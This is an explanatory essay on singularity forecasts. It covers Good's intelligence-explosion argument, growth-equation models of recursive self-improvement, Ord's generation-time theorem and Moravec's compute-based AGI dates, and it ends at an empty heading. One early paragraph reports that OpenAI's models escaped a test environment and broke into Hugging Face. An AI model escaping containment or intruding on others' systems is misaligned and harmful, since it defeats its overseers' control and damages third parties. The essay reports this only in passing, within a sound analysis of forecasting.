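# Singularity forecasts: whether exponential progress is assumed, and how expert opinion on AGI timelines and takeoff speed formed

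## What a singularity forecast claims

A singularity forecast is a prediction that artificial intelligence (AI) will take over the work of improving AI, and that progress will then speed up until machines are far more capable than people. Most such forecasts include an intermediate stage, artificial general intelligence (AGI), when AI can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do. The idea is almost as old as the computer. For decades novelists, futurists and internet forums gave it more attention than universities did, but by 2026 leaders of the largest AI companies were describing it as already happening. In July Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) disputes his remark. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a lecture to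 the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok, which he published as *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026).

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes three senses in which people use the word "singularity". In the loose sense, it is ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers places the core sense between these two, as an intelligence explosion in which machines design better machines, which in turn design better ones. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a causal sequence in which recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build the next) is the mechanism, the intelligence explosion is the process, and the singularity is the end state.

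Clark's main evidence is that AI has begun to work at the frontier of human science, sometimes autonomously. This fits the loose sense of "singularity" well but bears only indirectly on the core sense. Altman spoke days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports an expert's objection that the breach does not prove that the singularity is here. The objection seems right, because a break-in is evidence of what a system can do now, not of whether its successor will arrive any sooner.

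### Good's argument

The core sense goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, whose paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". With the links that later readers have supplied, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Suppose somebody builds an ultraintelligent machine.
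2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine is better at it than any person.
3. People designed this machine. A better designer than people can therefore design a better machine than this one.
4. The new machine is in the same position with respect to its own successor, and so on.
5. After enough rounds, human intelligence is far behind.

Good stated the definition, the point about design and the conclusion. He left the repetition implicit in his 1965 text, as the philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Chalmers spelled out why the machine should be able to improve on itself, not just on its human designers.

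The argument depends almost entirely on the improvement repeating. An ultraintelligent machine would by definition be better than people at designing machines, but the argument also assumes that each improvement in intelligence brings a matching improvement in the ability to design intelligence. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and regards it as the argument's most crucial assumption. In his example of how it could fail, a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Gains that halve in this way never add up to more than about 21%, however many generations follow, so there would be no explosion even though every machine would be smarter than its designer.

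The argument has two further gaps as a basis for forecasting. It gives no dates or quantities, so each round could take a weekend or twenty years. To conclude that the explosion would be fast, Chalmers adds a separate premise that machines beyond human level will run on much faster hardware than brains. The argument also concerns what machines could do rather than what will happen. Chalmers allows for this difference with the qualifier "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, a lack of inclination, or people deliberately stopping the process.

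Good had anticipated some of this in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined people first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at greater expense, one with that of a baby, and then one with that of the baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it for "a far more economical and larger machine". An "explosive development in science" would follow. In a note at the back, Good defines "explosive" as far faster than had ever occurred before in any science, which doesn't imply a particular growth curve. He also considers that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself, and suggests letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. The essay allows for a ceiling on machine intelligence, though Good thought the odds were against one.

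Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea of an intelligence explosion back to a 1959 paper by Good and quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to surpass people before long.

Good's 1965 forecast started with a machine far better than every human at everything. Forecasters today usually start with AI that matches human AI researchers or does part of their work, so they have to show that the self-improvement loop starts from this lower level.

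### Four claims in one

A complete singularity forecast makes at least four claims:

- **Arrival.** AGI, or some other named milestone, comes by a certain date.
- **Self-improvement.** AI then does a large part of the work of improving AI.
- **Acceleration.** Each round of improvement comes sooner than the last or brings a larger gain.
- **Persistence.** This goes on long enough to leave people far behind.

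None of these guarantees the next, and people do hold some while rejecting others. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the premise that AI systems could achieve recursive self-improvement, but 16 of the transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth. One scientist at a leading company objected to the "all or nothing view" that self-improvement is absent today and will one day suddenly work, and expected something much more gradual. The interviewers had invited 182 people and found many of the 25 through personal recommendation, so the counts are a poor guide to how common this combination of views is, but they do show that some people who build these systems hold it.

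AI can also help to improve AI well before AGI. Fortune (2026) reported, from OpenAI's own account, that the company now gets over three days' worth of research from its AI agents for each day its human researchers put in. If that figure is accurate, AI is contributing a great deal to AI research, but the next model won't necessarily arrive three times sooner, because each day's worth of research may improve models less than before. Ord therefore uses "recursive self-improvement" for the whole range, from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and whether the gains explode, multiply the speed of progress by some fixed amount, or quickly fizzle out.

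Even if progress accelerates over a few rounds of improvement, the acceleration may not last. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving systems, notes that larger gains in one generation do not necessarily shorten the next. The factors it lists that could slow the process include diminishing returns, limited computing power and the rising cost of checking results. In *From AGI to ASI*, the Google DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) take fast scenarios seriously but call sustained growth of the most explosive kind a strong assumption. They note that friction usually bends such curves into an S-shape in finite natural systems. Nobody knows where that bend is for the automation of AI research.

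Chalmers shows that the argument doesn't depend on a single quantity called intelligence. It needs one capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a second that people care about and that rises with the first. Whether the second does rise is an empirical question, and the answer will vary from case to case, so an explosion in AI research ability need not extend to every other capacity. Skill at doing science might well track skill at building AI, but Chalmers finds it less plausible that the capacity to be happy would.

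Some definitions also include a claim about society. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad, who rejects the hypothesis, defines it to include a break in human history after which humanity's fate depends largely on its dealings with artificial agents. Someone could accept all the growth claims and still doubt this one.

### Timeline and takeoff

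A *timeline* is a forecast of when AGI, or another named milestone, will arrive. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts from days to about a year, and a slow one takes years or decades. Someone with "short timelines" expects AGI soon but may expect either a fast or a slow takeoff.

In 1962 Good guessed 1978 for the whole development, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the century. No such machine existed by either date. This is strong evidence against his timeline but hardly any against the reasoning about machines that design machines, which was conditional on an ultraintelligent machine being built. In 2010, Chalmers combined a long timeline with a fairly quick takeoff. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades and put the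 chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one half, but he thought it not unreasonable to expect the later steps, from human level to far beyond, to take only years.

OpenAI has left open whether progress would speed up after the first AGI. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company describes the first AGI as just a point along a continuum, after which progress might continue at the rate of the past decade. It also says that an AGI able to accelerate its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and it prefers a slower takeoff because it thinks that would be easier to make safe.

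Different evidence bears on when AGI will arrive and how fast takeoff will be. A steady rise in the difficulty of the tasks AI can complete helps estimate when AI will match a human researcher. It is a much weaker guide to the years after that, because the trend was produced mostly by human researchers working at human speed, and the forecast is that this will change. Evidence that good research ideas are rapidly becoming harder to find would be a reason to expect a slow takeoff, but might move the expected date of AGI only a little.

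Timelines and takeoff speed aren't fully separate. If AI already speeds up AI research appreciably before AGI, the feedback loop also shortens the timeline, and a forecaster who extends the old trend will predict AGI too late. Hardware also links the two. In OpenAI's 2023 plan, Altman argued that a short timeline might lead to a slower takeoff, because less unused computing power would have accumulated for the first AGI to use. That proposed effect of timelines on takeoff speed needs its own support.

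### Linear, exponential and faster

Claims about takeoff concern the shape of a growth curve, usually one of three. Linear growth adds the same amount each year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each year, so every doubling takes equally long. In super-exponential growth, the factor keeps rising. The numbers below are invented and start from 1 in each case.

| Year | Linear: add 1 each year | Exponential: double each year | Super-exponential: multiply by 2, then 3, then 4 and so on |
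| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 |

The columns are identical after one year, and after two a small measurement error could hide the difference. By the fifth year they are far apart. Forecasters working from a short record often have the same difficulty telling trends apart.

The exponential growth in the middle column is also less dramatic than its reputation, because the percentage rate stays at 100% a year. AI has had growth of this kind for a long time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Taken literally, a forecast of exponential progress is a forecast that something like the past will continue. An intelligence explosion in the core sense requires the percentage rate to rise.

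Some super-exponential curves reach infinity at a finite date, a point mathematicians call a singularity. Chalmers quotes an example from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject. In it, computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and AI takes over the designing once it reaches human level. The first doubling takes two years. The AI designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. These intervals add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings happen within that time. The last column of the table, by contrast, stays finite in every year, however distant. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects a real infinity. Those who use such models think that the curve may fit for a while, perhaps across a very large range of capability, before growth meets some limit.

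Whether AI progress is exponential also depends on which quantity is measured and on what scale. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, grows about tenfold a year, or about a thousandfold in three years. If capability is proportional to effective compute, it grows a thousandfold too. If each tenfold increase instead adds a fixed amount of capability, capability grows linearly. They think the truth could lie anywhere between these two cases. Chalmers makes a related point about intelligence, that a measure on which the explosion argument works can almost certainly be rescaled into one on which it fails.

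In practice, people use "exponential" for anything fast. I. J. Good expected work on AI to "expand exponentially" for about eight years from 1962, but gave no rate. Field and colleagues told their interviewees that an intelligence explosion means AI developing better AI, "faster and better than the last time", resulting in exponential growth. But if each round takes less time than the one before and brings at least the same percentage gain, growth is faster than exponential. Interviewees could therefore have accepted the definition with different curves in mind. People also use "singularity" loosely. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that only growth that reaches infinity has a singularity in the mathematical sense, but that people apply the term to the outcome of any rapid takeoff.

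### Assumed, derived or measured

Evaluating a forecast requires asking where its acceleration comes from. Yudkowsky's four-year limit combines a measurement, assumptions and a derivation. Observers had *measured* that computing speed doubled about every two years. Yudkowsky *assumed* that each doubling would still take two years of designers' work, with no limit and no rise in difficulty, and that faster designers would need nothing else, such as time to build factories. He *derived* the four-year limit from these premises, and the arithmetic is correct. The forecast is only as credible as its assumptions, however, and Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete. More recent forecasts use better data and more careful models, but their contents can be sorted in the same way.

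Few people do this sorting themselves, and many rely on experts, so it matters how the experts formed their beliefs. In interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers at the leading companies said they regularly discussed AI self-improvement at work, with encouragement from their leaders. An academic interviewee said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The company researchers may have seen more of the evidence. They may also have learned their expectations from one another, or taken the job because they already held them. In either of those last two cases, a hundred experts who agree could represent far fewer than a hundred independent judgements.

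## Which growth curve a self-improvement loop produces

Mathematical models of self-improvement usually start from an equation in which the speed of progress depends on the capability that AI has already reached. The most common one is

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is AI capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The power r is the *growth exponent*, which determines how strongly capability feeds back into progress. Doubling A doubles the rate of progress when r is 1, raises it by about 41% when r is 0.5, and nearly triples it when r is 1.5. In the table below, A starts at 1 and k is 1.

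| Growth exponent r | A at t = 1 | A at t = 1.9 | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 | The percentage growth rate keeps falling |
| 1 | 2.72 | 6.7 | The percentage growth rate stays the same |
| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | A reaches infinity at t = 2 |

The doubling times explain the infinity in the last row. With r = 1, every doubling takes 0.69 units of time. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before. With r = 1.5, the first doubling takes 0.59 units and each later one takes 29% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two units of time.

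In this family of equations, any growth faster than exponential (r above 1) takes A to infinity in finite time, as the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. If the exponent is 1 + 1/n, A reaches infinity at t = n. An exponent of 1.01 therefore delays the singularity until t = 100, and at t = 1.9, A is 6.8, compared with 6.7 for exponential growth. Exponential growth requires r to be exactly 1, a condition economists call a knife-edge.

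### Early models of the loop

The argument behind Yudkowsky's four-year limit, with doublings of two years, one year, six months and so on, goes back to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Ord retells Solomonoff's model with the same numbers. The original model, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff 1985), is more gradual. It starts when machines match the whole community of computer scientists. One such community doubles computing power per dollar every four years, and a larger one does so proportionally faster. A fixed yearly budget adds artificial scientists, and each dollar buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. Once the community is large, it grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size, which corresponds to r = 2.

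In this model, a smaller budget delays the singularity, but less than proportionally. If one year's spending could buy a second community's worth of machines at the starting prices, growth becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about eleven years, and with a hundredth, just over twenty-one. Solomonoff did not believe growth would become infinite, and wrote that such results usually indicate that the equations are breaking down. He concluded only that growth of at least a hundredfold in the eleven years seemed very likely. Even that depends on his assumption that computing keeps getting cheaper in proportion to the labour applied to it, without becoming harder to improve.

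In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) tested how optimistic the assumptions linking world knowledge W to computing speed V must be to produce a singularity. He first supposed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing speed. Speed then grows exponentially if people add knowledge at a steady pace, and reaches a singularity if computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed. He judged the multiplication too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and tried weaker assumptions. Growth is exponential if V is proportional to W, but the singularity returns if V is proportional to W squared. Moravec found the squared relationship surprisingly tame, because it requires only that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge.

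When Moravec's equations came up on a mailing list that year, the programmer Hal Finney objected that diminishing returns would stop knowledge from growing in proportion to computing power. The economist Robin Hanson (1999), in *Re: Hans Moravec*, thought the more serious problem was that anybody can write down equations, "some of which have singularities, and some of which don't". He proposed choosing those that had best explained past economic growth. He also pointed out that diminishing returns to each input alone do not rule out acceleration. Doubling only the computers, or only the researchers, may bring less than double the output, while doubling everything together brings more than double. Acceleration depends on whether AI turns an input that used to grow independently into one that grows with output.

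### Jones's research equation

Later modellers largely took Hanson's advice. Their usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in technology:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology. In models of AI research it is usually the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work a given amount of computing power can do.
- L is the amount of research labour.
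- δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ, which is at most 1, measures how well research effort adds up. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate and obstruct one another, so twice as many produce less than twice the progress. With λ = 0.5, they produce about 41% more.
- β, which is greater than 0, measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones.

If the number of researchers stays constant, the growth exponent is 1 − β, which is below 1, so technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones attributed past exponential growth to exponential growth in the number of researchers.

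Dividing both sides by A gives the version in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, in which the percentage growth rate of efficiency (A) is proportional to L^λ A^(−β). Each doubling of research labour (L) multiplies that rate by 2^λ, and each doubling of efficiency divides it by 2^β. The two effects cancel if efficiency doubles λ/β times for every doubling of labour, and this fraction is called the returns ratio. It is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles, because cumulative research doubles in step with a workforce that grows exponentially. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) derives this link by integrating Jones's equation.

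So far L stands for people, whose numbers do not depend on AI. The feedback loop appears when AI does the research:

1. Suppose all research labour comes from AI. The amount of it is then computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which software uses that power, so L = CA.
2. Putting this into Jones's equation gives dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β).
3. Collecting the powers of A gives dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).
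4. If computing power is constant, δC^λ is just a number, and the result is the equation dA/dt = kA^r with r = 1 + λ − β.

This exponent exceeds 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, that is, when the returns ratio λ/β is above 1. This is because doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which leads to λ/β further doublings of efficiency. If the ratio is above 1, each doubling leads to more than one further doubling.

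In this model, a ratio above 1 implies that growth accelerates, but it doesn't determine how sharply. In one invented example, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, so the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2. In another, λ = 0.15 and β = 0.1, which gives the same ratio but an exponent of only 1.05. With the same starting level and the same k, the model takes four times as long to reach infinity in the second example. Estimates of the ratio lie on both sides of 1. Tadepalli puts the ratio for efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

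The substitution L = CA also adds assumptions that Jones did not make. It assumes that copies of an AI can supply unlimited research labour, whatever the quality of each copy. Tadepalli objects that on this view some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Ord notes that a model in which only efficiency grows describes a "labour explosion", where the number of AI workers grows but their intelligence does not. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter. Solomonoff doubted the other assumption, that λ is at most 1. He expected the parts of one large machine to communicate so much better than people do that a machine with n times the capacity would be worth far more than n scientists.

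### Faster than exponential without a singularity

Between exponential growth and a singularity there is some room, which the equation dA/dt = kA^r hides. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, worked through the powers above 1 and rejected them. He preferred an equation whose extra term is the logarithm of capability:

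dA/dt = kA log A

The logarithm rises so slowly that growth never reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth is *double exponential*, meaning that the percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil's actual equation adds a term A to the right-hand side, which allows growth to start from A = 1. With k = 1, A is 5.6 at t = 1, about 295 at t = 1.9 and about 190 million at t = 3. This curve is above the r = 1.5 curve until shortly before t = 1.9, although only the r = 1.5 curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

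Kurzweil justified the logarithm with a network effect. The benefit to each user of a network grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of users, n, so the network's total value is proportional to n log n. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had suggested n squared, which would produce a singularity in a growth equation. Kurzweil also thought that a double exponential fitted the history of computing, and that infinite knowledge was hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. The last reason is weak support for the equation, because a double exponential also exceeds every finite limit, though later.

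In his 2026 paper, Ord sets out what distinguishes the two cases for any continuous equation of the form dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that turns the current capability into a rate of progress. At capability A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ all the way to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

If this total is finite, A reaches infinity at t*. Ord calls this the *blow-up condition*. He adds that f(A) must be positive at every level on the way, because A could not grow past a level where progress stopped. For f(A) = A^1.5 starting at 1, the total is 2, as in the table. The total is infinite for f(A) = A and for f(A) = A log A, but raising the logarithm to any power above 1 makes it finite. The mathematics is not new. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) applies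 the same test under its standard name, the Osgood criterion, and Moravec had found the boundary between the finite and infinite cases by experiment in 2003.

Growth in this gap, such as A log A, looks like a rare exception if the true equation has the form kA^r with an unknown r. Ord replies that this form is itself an assumption. He finds A log A plausible if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises slightly, in proportion to the logarithm of their number, as the others' discoveries spread. He concedes that the gap is narrow, and that duplicated work or a growing scarcity of ideas could easily push growth out of it. He writes that the possibility would be little more than an interesting footnote if AI research were a smooth process.

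### Generation time

All these equations treat feedback as immediate, so that research speeds up the moment A rises. In practice a better training method helps AI research only after somebody has used it to train a model and put that model to work. Ord therefore replaces the smooth curve with steps:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

where n counts trips around the loop. No choice of f can now produce infinity at any particular step, because only finitely many steps come before it and each adds a finite amount. Take f(A) = A², starting from 1. The smooth version is infinite at t = 1. The stepped version runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, and if each step takes one unit of time, it has only reached 2 at t = 1.

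A smooth equation can still be a good approximation of growth that happens in steps. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, and models that ignore the steps are usually adequate. In AI development a step may last months or years. Ignoring the steps causes little error while capability takes much longer than one step to double, but a large error once each doubling takes about as long as a step, as must happen in any model that approaches a singularity.

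To connect steps with dates, Ord defines the *generation time*, Tₙ, as the time the nth trip around the loop takes. If every trip takes at least some minimum time, however short, a singularity is impossible. If generation times shrink towards zero, whether a singularity occurs depends on how fast they shrink. If trips take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, infinitely many fit within one year. Trips that take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also become arbitrarily short, but their total time grows without limit, so only a finite number fit into any finite period, about 12,000 in the first ten years.

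This leads to what Ord calls the Singularity Theorem. A has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- **The Zeno condition.** The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many trips fit into a finite period.
- **The boundlessness condition.** A eventually passes every finite level as the trips accumulate.

If the Zeno condition fails, only finitely many trips can finish before any given date, and since each adds a finite gain, A is still finite on that date. If boundlessness fails, A stays below some fixed level even after infinitely many trips. When both conditions hold, A passes every level within a finite time. Even enormous gains on each trip therefore cannot compensate for generation times that shrink too slowly. If the generation times do shrink fast enough, the gains do not have to grow. Adding 1 on each trip is enough, and so is adding 1, then 1/2,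 then 1/3, and so on.

Solomonoff's loop can meet the Zeno condition because faster computers shorten the time artificial designers need for the next improvement. Ord credits Moravec with showing that speed doesn't have to double with each generation to meet it. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the generation times are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64 times the first. If it is only n times as fast, the total is infinite.

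The theorem is exact, but it is a poor guide to how dramatic an explosion would be. Ord compares two loops. In the first, which has no singularity, generation times shrink as 1/n and each trip multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, which has one, generation times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, but the nth trip adds only 1/n to A. Both start at A = 1, with a first trip of one year. After four trips, or about two years, A is a 620-digit number in the first loop. In the second it is about 3, and it will not become infinite for about another 98 years.

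Doubling time differs from generation time because it also depends on how large each gain is. In the stepped sequence above, every trip takes equally long, but A doubles once on the first trip and more than ten times on the fifth. The doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays constant. A falling doubling time is therefore a sign of faster-than-exponential growth, but not of a singularity.

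Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar limit with a different model, in which there is a delay before an improvement feeds back through a successor system. He defines a reproduction number, by analogy with epidemics, as the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, a small extra improvement grows over successive development cycles. Adding researchers or computing power speeds up this growth only to a point. If the reproduction number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the extra improvement can at most double every six months, however much research the company does, unless the cycle gets shorter.

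### When the loop cannot get any shorter

Whether a singularity is realistic thus depends on how far generation times can fall. Ord thinks they are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. In his examples, designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the most advanced chips, takes decades. Improving pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, takes months. An AI system can redesign its scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and manages its work, in seconds. But the fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI researcher good, so they probably stop producing gains unless the slower loops also advance. These judgements about engineering don't follow from the theorem, and nobody has measured how short a generation can get.

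With a floor on generation time, and a fixed percentage gain on each trip, Ord expects an explosion to go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall, so the percentage growth rate climbs and growth is faster than exponential.
3. Generation times reach their floor. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
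4. Capability approaches a ceiling, and the curve flattens into an S-shape.

Suppose, for illustration, that each trip around the loop doubles capability, that the first trip takes twelve months, and that each later trip takes 10% less time than the one before. With no lower limit on trip time, capability would reach infinity after exactly ten years. Now suppose that no trip can take less than a month. This limit takes effect after 24 trips and a little over nine years, when capability has risen about 17-million-fold. From then on, capability doubles once a month. Because the two cases are identical until the limit takes effect, a singular curve fitted to those nine years would match perfectly but wrongly predict infinite capability at the ten-year mark.

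The floor leads to linear rather than exponential growth in the third phase if each trip adds a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage. The height of the ceiling is also uncertain. Even a perfect reasoner could not know everything without doing experiments, and progress could stop well below that level. It could stop at the best performance that silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data allow, or at some weakness in the AI that started the process. Ord warns against assuming that an explosion continues until AI is as intelligent as anything could be. The power laws in Jones's equation cannot represent a ceiling. However quickly ideas become harder to find, progress in the equation slows but never stops, so a modeller who wants a plateau has to add one.

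### What a finite record can show

Jafari and colleagues propose that operators use their own logs to track the growth exponent, which measures how steeply the rate of improvement rises with capability, and tighten controls or shut a system down when the exponent crosses a threshold. Their theorem applies only if improvement outpaces capability by a fixed margin at every level above some starting point. Company logs cover only the levels that AI has already reached, so they can't show whether this condition will hold at higher ones.

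Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, returns observed over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity. Whether a singularity occurs depends on the total time progress takes across all levels of capability, so faster growth at one level can make up for slower growth at another. A system whose returns have been above 1 so far may hit sharply diminishing returns at the next level, and one whose returns have been below 1 could find a better research method and take off later. Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Under the equation kA^r, this pattern would point to a singularity. But if the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, growth is faster than exponential and never reaches infinity.

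Measurement error makes this harder still. After 1.9 units of time, exponents of 1 and 1.01 differ by about 2% in capability, which is far too small a difference for existing measures of AI to detect. The choice of scale alone can also change the apparent curve. Burtsev adds that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. Heavy spending can produce rapid progress without strong feedback, and a loop that has just become self-amplifying may grow too slowly to notice.

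Ord still counts measured returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also consider whether returns are rising or falling, and how quickly and how far generation times can shrink. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

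### Which results survive a change of equation

Faster-than-exponential growth must end in a singularity if it follows the equation dA/dt = kA^r, but it need not under most alternatives, including Kurzweil's logarithm, steps of fixed length and equations with a fixed delay. Tadepalli considers two definitions of an intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration and a rise to infinity in finite time, and finds that the same conditions produce both. That is correct for the power laws in that model, but not for self-improvement in general. Any forecast date calculated from when a curve reaches infinity also depends on the chosen equation.

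The threshold in the returns ratio is more robust. If improvements arrive in steps of equal length and Jones's equation governs the size of each step, the percentage gain per step is proportional to A^(λ−β). This gain rises when λ/β is above 1 and falls when it is below 1, so the ratio still separates acceleration from slowdown even though A never reaches infinity. Burtsev's model uses a different equation, but its reproduction number has a similar threshold at 1. In both models, acceleration lasts only while the feedback outweighs the rising difficulty of research.

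The limit from generation time is more general because it doesn't depend on f. If each trip around the loop takes some minimum time and brings a finite gain, growth cannot reach infinity by any finite date. This rules out very little that matters in practice, since growth can still be double exponential or reach a 620-digit number within a few trips.

In an interview recorded in July (Wiblin 2026), Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. This forecast depends on judgements about AI that go beyond his theorem. He also doesn't find the absence of a singularity reassuring. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old speed, and society would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance.

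## Dating human-level AI from the growth of computing power

The equations for self-improvement describe how progress might go once AI does the research, but not when that will start. The oldest numerical method for dating human-level AI relies on the price of computers. It has three steps:

1. Estimate how much computation a human brain performs.
2. Extend the trend in how much computation a fixed sum of money buys.
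3. Read off the year in which that sum buys a brain's worth.

Suppose a brain performs N operations per second, the budget buys C today, and every year it buys g times as much as the year before. The wait in years is then

t = log(N/C) / log(g)

Because N, the estimate for the brain, is inside a logarithm, a tenfold error in it changes the wait by the same few years however long the wait is. An error in g matters more because it scales the entire wait.

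### Moravec's calculation

Hans Moravec began using this method because his computers were too slow. In the early 1970s he was working on computer vision, and his laboratory's mainframe could not do even simple stereo vision in real time. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought that existing machines were powerful enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls making several rough estimates of the computing power needed, and then a more careful one for his book *Mind Children* (1988).

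He started from the retina, the best-understood major circuit in the human nervous system. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives the details of the retina's work, and Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, gives the growth rate. In round numbers, the calculation goes like this:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each signals edges or movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
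2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching a retina takes a billion (10^9) operations per second.
3. Moravec scaled this up by neuron count, multiplying by 10,000. The whole brain then needs 10^13 operations per second.
4. In the mid-1980s, a workstation costing tens of thousands of dollars performed about a million (10^6). The gap is a factor of 10^7.
5. Machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, or about 41% a year. At that rate, closing the gap takes 47 years, which leads to the early 2030s.

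In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach this power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Both dates use the same estimate of the brain's power and differ only in the price of the machine, and the method gives no reason to prefer one price over the other. Moravec's earlier dates also depended on money. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble enough hardware in about ten years, but by the end of the decade it was clear that nobody would fund one.

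The estimate of the brain's computing power was also uncertain. In *Brain limits*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle reasoned from the retina in much the same way and got a range of 10^12 to 10^14, mainly because estimates of the number of neurons in the brain varied a hundredfold. At Moravec's growth rate, computing power would take about 13 years to grow that much. Moravec later scaled by volume instead of neuron count, because brain neurons tend to be larger than retinal ones, and arrived at 10^14. Computing costs had meanwhile fallen faster than he had expected, so his date for a $1,000 machine stayed at about 2030.

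He didn't expect the software to arrive as soon as the hardware did. In 1991 he expected robots to retrace the evolution of animal minds. Machines with the brainpower of a reptile would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals between 2000 and 2010, later ones would learn and then simulate the world, and by 2040 they would have most human abilities. This schedule was a judgement about robotics research and didn't follow from any calculation about the retina.

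### Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg

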